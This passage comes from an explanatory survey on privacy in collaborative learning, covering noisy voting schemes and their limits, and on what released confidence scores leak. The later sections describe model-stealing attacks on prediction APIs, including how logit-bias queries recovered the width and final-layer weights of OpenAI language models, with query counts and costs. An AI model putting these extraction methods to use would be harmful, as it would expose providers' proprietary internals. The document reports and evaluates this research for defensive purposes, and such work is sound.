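| CaPriDe | A total loss in each round, to the owner of the data | Nobody, unless the parties choose to | No third party, but no privacy proof either |

In SPEED, each teacher adds a little noise to its vote, encrypts it and sends it to a server. The noise is drawn from a distribution chosen so that the teachers' contributions add up to exactly the Laplace noise that PATE uses. The server adds the votes and finds the winner without decrypting them, and only the student can decrypt the answer. Finding the winner among ten classes took just under four seconds and agreed with the unencrypted calculation 99.4% of the time on MNIST. Some teachers might reveal their noise to each other, so Grivet Sébert and colleagues prove how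 much the privacy guarantee weakens as the share of honest teachers falls. This is useful because the hospitals need not all trust one party.

*PRICURE* (Jarin and Eshete, 2021) splits each model and each input into random shares for two servers, which send their partial results to an aggregator. The aggregator reconstructs every model's full output, then adds noise and releases the label. The client and the model owners therefore have to trust the aggregator with the confidence scores that CaPC hides.

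The reported accuracy is also hard to reconcile with the stated privacy. With 50 models and ε = 0.05, PRICURE reached 92.6% accuracy on MNIST. If one model can change a count by 1, PRICURE's formula gives Laplace noise with a scale of 20. With that much noise, even a digit that all 50 models voted for would have the highest noisy count only about 62% of the time. The system converts the models' outputs to whole numbers by multiplying them by about 100, so the aggregator may have added the noise to totals much larger than vote counts. In that case, one model could change a total by far more than 1, and the real ε would be much higher than 0.05.

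*CaPriDe Learning*, by Tastan and Nandakumar, avoids both labels and a guardian. Each participant publishes its training inputs in encrypted form. The others run their models on these inputs and compute, under encryption, how far their predictions are from the owner's. The owner decrypts only one total over all its samples. The argument for privacy is that the owner cannot break this total down into separate predictions. That is plausible for a single total, since 1,024 samples with ten classes have 10,240 unknown logits, but it is not a proof. Tastan and Nandakumar mention that participants could add differentially private noise, but they do not require it.

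The training step also has a gap. To learn from the other model, the owner must know how the total would change if its own predictions changed, which depends on the other model's logits for each sample. The published algorithm gives the owner only the total, so a working version may have to release more.

CaPriDe's advantage is that it works for small groups. In tests on CIFAR-10 with evenly divided data, the average gain was 1.58 points for two participants and 5.52 for ten. But a participant with 1,024 images would need about an hour of encrypted computation per round, or about eight hours for larger images of skin lesions.

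### Where the guarantees stop

Noisy voting needs many voters. If five hospitals all vote for pneumonia and the aggregator adds Laplace noise with a scale of 20, "healthy" still wins about 44% of the time. Making the label as reliable as it was with a 90–10 vote among 100 hospitals would require reducing the noise so much that ε rises to 1.6 per label. Choquette-Choo and colleagues acknowledge that CaPC would be more practical if it worked with fewer than 50 parties.

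They suggest that a hospital could split its data among several models and cast several votes. This protects single records just as well but weakens the protection of the hospital as a whole. A hospital with five votes can change the counts five times as much, so its ε is up to five times as high. Overlapping data causes a similar problem. The proof assumes that each record belongs to one party, but a patient who has been to three of the hospitals could influence three votes.

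Disagreement between models is also a practical limit. A hospital will mostly ask about cases where its own model is uncertain, and other hospitals' models may be just as divided on them. These queries use the most privacy budget, and an aggregator with a threshold will not answer them. If the disagreement comes from a rare disease that only two hospitals have seen, the other hospitals will probably outvote the two that are right.

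Every label also uses up part of a fixed privacy budget. A hospital with a budget of 550 labels that asks about two patients a day would run out in nine months. PATE avoids this by training a student model and then no longer querying the teachers. A CaPC hospital can do the same with its own model, but it cannot keep querying the other parties indefinitely. The CaPC experiments also count the budget separately for each asking party, so two hospitals that pool their labels learn more about the other parties' data than either budget accounts for.

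Collusion can do more damage than that, because the guardian receives one share of each answering party's vote and the asking party holds the matching share. If the two cooperate, they can work out how every hospital voted, without any noise. Choquette-Choo and colleagues also say that ε grows in proportion to the number of corrupted parties. This scaling seems cautious for parties that only answer, since differential privacy already allows for an observer who knows everyone else's vote. Dziedzic and colleagues list protection against colluding parties and a dishonest guardian as future work.

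Even when everybody follows the rules, the guarantee covers only the answering parties' training data. It does not cover the X-ray in the query, which CaPC protects by encryption, and it does not hide how the votes were divided. *In Differential Privacy, There is Truth* (2022) describes an attacker who recovers the vote counts by sending the same query many times and counting how often each noisy answer comes back. In the 55–45 example, "healthy" would come back about 379 times in 1,000 queries, and solving the formula for the gap would give the counts to within about one vote. A hundred queries would give the gap to within about four votes, at a total ε of no more than 5.8.

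An ordinary server could notice the repeated query and return the same answer each time. In CaPC, the X-ray arrives encrypted, so the answering hospitals cannot see that the queries are identical, and only the budget limits the attack.

### What the missing scores would have told the user

A hospital that receives only the label "pneumonia" cannot tell whether the vote was 90 to 10 or 51 to 49. It therefore can't rank its patients by risk, send only uncertain cases to a specialist or choose its own threshold for treatment. For a dangerous disease, a doctor might want to act when 20 of 100 models vote for it, but the label would be "healthy". If the system refuses to answer when the vote is divided, the hospital recovers some of this information, because an answer then suggests that most of the models agreed.

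Papernot and colleagues compared student models trained on the winning labels of 50 teacher models with students trained on the teachers' combined confidence scores, without noise in either case. The scores made the students more accurate, but the researchers judged the improvement too small to justify the extra privacy loss.

Releasing the noisy counts would be a compromise. Under the basic accounting, this loses no more privacy per label than releasing only the label, but it gives up the smaller privacy loss that can be proved when the models agree. With a noise scale of 20, each count would also typically be off by about 28 votes, so a true vote of 90 to 10 could easily appear as 65 to 35. Averaging the counts over many similar patients would give a useful estimate of how often the models disagree, but a doctor deciding about one patient would learn little more than the label.

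## Evidence from systems in use

Most of the evidence from working systems comes from prediction services, not from collaborative learning. These services host a model and charge customers for each prediction on the inputs they send. Customers already know their inputs, but the scores can reveal the model and sometimes facts about its training data. A customer can solve for the model's weights from known features, using the same equations that let the bank solve for features, such as deposits, from known weights.

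### Copying models from commercial services

*Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) examined services from Amazon, Microsoft, Google, BigML and PredictionIO. All except PredictionIO returned confidence scores with the label. Amazon gave scores to 16 significant digits and BigML to five decimal places. Three decimal places were enough for the bank to estimate the applicant's deposits to within about 12.

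They then ran attacks on Amazon's and BigML's live services, using models they had trained in their own accounts as stand-ins for a victim's.

| Service | Model and training data | Queries | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Logistic regression, handwritten digits | 650 | 70 seconds |
| Amazon | Logistic regression, census records | 1,485 | 149 seconds |
| BigML | Decision tree, credit records | 1,150 | 631 seconds |
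| BigML | Decision tree, survey about steak | 4,013 | 2,088 seconds |

The copies gave the same label as the originals on every input tested. At Amazon's price of $0.0001 per prediction, the two Amazon attacks cost 7 and 15 cents.

The digits model has ten classes, each with 64 weights and a constant, so it has 650 unknowns. The attack used 650 queries, one for each unknown, but could probably have used far fewer. The researchers treated the scores as non-linear equations, but the logarithm of the ratio of two softmax scores is linear in the weights, as in the bank's calculation. Each query gives nine such linear equations, so 65 queries with precise scores would in principle be enough.

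The attack on the decision trees used the label and score as a marker for the leaf that an input had reached. BigML also accepted inputs with missing values and listed the features that the tree had used, which reduced the queries needed to attack the credit model from 1,722 to 1,150. In a local test on a tree with 193 leaves but only 28 distinct markers, the attack matched 92% of the tree's predictions on test data when it queried only complete inputs, and 100% when it used incomplete ones. A system that rounds its scores may therefore still leak information through other parts of its output.

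The attacks also revealed facts about training data. By default, Amazon's service sorted each numeric feature into bins that held equal numbers of training records. The researchers found the edges of these bins by looking for the input values at which the output changed. If a feature has ten bins, the fifth edge is that feature's median in the training data, so a customer could learn the median income of the people in a private dataset.

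Copying a model can also reduce the number of queries needed to attack individuals. In a local test with a face-recognition model of 40 people, the known attack needed about 20,600 queries to reconstruct one face, or about 800,000 for all 40. Tramèr and colleagues copied the model with 41,216 queries and reconstructed all 40 faces from the copy, with results that looked the same as those from the original model.

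### What labels alone gave away

To test whether withholding the scores would stop these attacks, the researchers repeated them with labels only, on local models rather than the live services. The table gives the average number of queries and how often the copy agreed with the original on test data.

| Model | With scores | With labels only |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, two classes | 41 queries, 100% | 827 queries, over 99% |
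| Logistic regression, more classes | 260 queries, 100% | 26,000 queries, over 99.9% |
| Small neural network | 5,410 queries, over 99.9% | 108,200 queries, 99.2% |

Without the confidence scores, the attacks needed 20 to 100 times as many queries, but they would still have been cheap. At Amazon's 2016 price, 26,000 queries cost $2.60 and 108,200 cost less than $11. At a tenth of a second per query, 108,200 queries would take three hours. Protection would therefore have depended mainly on limiting queries, and a limit strict enough to stop the attack might also stop ordinary customers. The tests did not cover decision trees that return only labels.

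Rounding confidence scores gave less protection than withholding them. Rounding to four or five decimals did not weaken the attack on logistic regression, so BigML's five decimals gave no protection against it. With two or three decimals the copies were worse, but still much better than copies made from labels. Attacks on decision trees were more sensitive to rounding, because it makes more leaves look alike. For most of the classification trees tested, rounding to three or four decimals severely weakened the attack.

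### Token scores from language models

A large language model is also a classifier. It writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token in its vocabulary is a class. OpenAI's models had vocabularies of about 100,000 tokens, so a full confidence vector would contain that many scores. In early 2024, OpenAI's interface returned the logarithms of at most five of these scores. Its logit bias setting let customers add a number to a token's logit to encourage or ban that token.

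The scores of a language model are not independent of each other. The model summarises the text so far in a list of numbers, typically a few thousand and fewer than the tokens in its vocabulary, and computes each logit as a weighted sum of that list. Suppose the list has two numbers, x and y, and the vocabulary has four tokens with logits x, y, x + y and 2x − y. Anyone who sees enough answers will notice that the third logit is always the sum of the first two. The number of logits that vary freely, here two, is the length of the list, which is called the model's width.

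Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, recovered the widths of five OpenAI models with the company's permission. They did this by adjusting the logit bias so that the interface showed scores outside the top five. OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were exact.

| Model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of the whole final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
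| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

For ada and babbage, the researchers also recovered the weights of the final layer, up to a transformation that cannot be determined from the scores. They did not attempt this on the other models, and OpenAI asked them not to publish the width of the GPT-3.5 models. They know of no way to extend the attack beyond one layer and see no immediate practical consequence of recovering that layer. A few released scores can thus disclose exact internal facts about a commercial model, but the recovered information is far from a copy of the model.

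In the same month, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) published a similar attack in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* and estimated that gpt-3.5-turbo had a width of about 4,096, for under $1,000 in queries. They measured a width between 4,600 and 4,650 but chose 4,096 because widths are usually powers of two and errors in the data can only push the measurement up. This assumption is reasonable but can be wrong, since babbage-002 has a confirmed width of 1,536, which is not a power of two.

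The same relationship between the scores weakens a top-k limit. Once an observer has collected enough full outputs from a model with a width of 4,096, it needs only about 4,096 scores from a new output to calculate the other 96,000 or so. Finlayson and colleagues estimate that recovering a full output this way would take about 800 requests instead of 20,000 or more. Small random differences between OpenAI's answers to the same query did not prevent the attack, because the gap between the two highest scores showed which version of the output each answer came from.

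Hiding the scores only partly solved the problem. A customer who sees only the chosen token can raise another token's bias until the model chooses that token, and the bias needed reveals the gap between the two logits. The bank used the same idea when it submitted false incomes to find where the label changed. In tests by Carlini and colleagues, the best attack without scores was slightly less precise and needed 3.7 queries per logit, about 15 times as many as the 0.25 needed when the interface returned the top five scores.

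These findings concern the provider's secrets, not personal data. *What do your logits know?* (2026) comes closer to private inputs by testing whether the highest logits reveal attributes of the input that the user's question did not concern. With only the top 20 logits, as a standard interface would provide, simple classifiers still predicted many of these attributes better than chance, though less accurately than with fuller access to the model. As few as 100 examples were enough. A customer who supplied the input learns little from this, but someone who receives scores for an input they cannot see could learn something that the label does not show.

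### How providers changed what they release

OpenAI and Google both changed their interfaces in response to the attack by Carlini and colleagues, either blocking it or making it more expensive. Finlayson and colleagues argue that limiting the scores is not enough in theory, because an attacker who can adjust the logits needs to see only the chosen token. They consider it effective to remove logit bias, since they know of no attack that works without it, but customers use it to block unwanted words and control the text.

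In 2026, the main providers' newest models release much less than the models that the researchers attacked:

- **OpenAI.** OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference page for its chat interface, still lists both token scores and logit bias, but warns that support differs between models, especially reasoning models. A post in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on the company's developer forum, quotes an error message for the GPT-5 series saying that reasoning models do not support the scores. Some older models did return them. In another thread, *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?*, a user shows a working request for 20 scores per token from GPT-4.1 nano.
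- **Google.** Google's *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning* explains how to get token scores from Gemini 2.5 Flash. J_Kvt, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, a thread on Google's developer forum, reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash did not return them. A reply said that this was intended for all 3.X models.
- **Anthropic.** Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* describes an interface that lets software written for OpenAI's models use Claude. It ignores requests for token scores and logit bias, and the field for scores in its answers is always empty.

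OpenAI has also announced shutdown dates for older models. The GPT-3.5 chat model that Carlini and colleagues attacked was due to shut down on September 28, 2026, and the version that Finlayson and colleagues studied on October 23, along with GPT-4.1 nano.

Providers made the 2024 changes in direct response to the published attacks, but the reasons for the later changes are less clear. J_Kvt asked whether Google had removed the scores on purpose and was told that it had, but not why. Providers may want to make their models harder to copy, or find the scores less meaningful for models that reason before they answer. The trend towards releasing less is therefore weak evidence that providers regard scores as a privacy risk.

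### What carries over to collaborative learning

None of these attacks targeted a collaborative system. Luo and colleagues, Jiang and colleagues, and Shi and colleagues did attack collaborative learning, but they used public datasets divided among simulated parties. Evidence from real services can still show which of their assumptions are realistic.

The server in federated distillation is in the position most like a customer's. In one round of Li and Wang's design, the server receives each client's scores on about eight times as many inputs as it took to copy the digits model on Amazon. A client using a simple logistic regression would therefore probably reveal its exact weights in the first round. Modern neural networks have millions of weights, so the server would normally get only an imitation of the client's model, like the copies Wan and colleagues made.

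The bank in vertical federated learning has less control because it can change only its own features. If the fintech company keeps its weights secret, the bank could vary age and income to work out its own weights and the total effect of the company's features on each score gap. It would need more information, such as a few complete customer records, to divide that total between deposits and purchases. The query counts from commercial services therefore do not apply to the bank.

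In some designs, the bank receives more than the final scores. Yu and colleagues describe systems in which each passive party sends its own partial result and a fixed function, such as a sum, combines them. If two companies take part and the bank sees each unencrypted partial result, it learns what each company contributed, not just their combined effect on the final scores. Limiting the final output gives little protection in such a system unless encryption also hides the partial results.

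In joint prediction, several models usually contribute to each answer. Tramèr and colleagues suspect that such combinations are harder to copy than a single model, but they did not test this. Even when the separate predictions are hidden, the client still sees the final output under Seo and colleagues' definition of federated inference. If that output is a full confidence vector, a client could query the system repeatedly and train a copy of the combined model without breaking any encryption. The output privacy recommended in NIST's guidance would not prevent this, because it covers only the training data.

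A lack of published attacks on live collaborative systems would be weak evidence that they are safe. Anyone can open an account with a prediction service, but only members have access to a partnership between a bank and a fintech company, and they have little reason to publish what they infer about each other. The other parties also could not detect an attack by a semi-honest member, which receives the scores legitimately and does the calculation on its own computers. Even the attacker may not know whether the attack succeeded, because checking an estimate of someone's deposits requires the true figure.

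The ease of copying models from commercial services does not show that members of real partnerships are exploiting each other's scores. Contracts and the risk of losing a partner may deter them, and real data may be noisier or less predictable than the public datasets in the experiments. Yu and colleagues note that privacy research on vertical federated learning lags far behind that on the horizontal form.

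Tests with the participants' consent could provide better evidence. OpenAI let researchers attack its models, confirmed their results and kept the sensitive figures private. A partnership could similarly let a trusted tester run the known attacks on its real outputs and let the passive party compare the estimates with the true values. This would measure leakage under the partnership's own settings, including how many decimals it releases and how many queries it allows.
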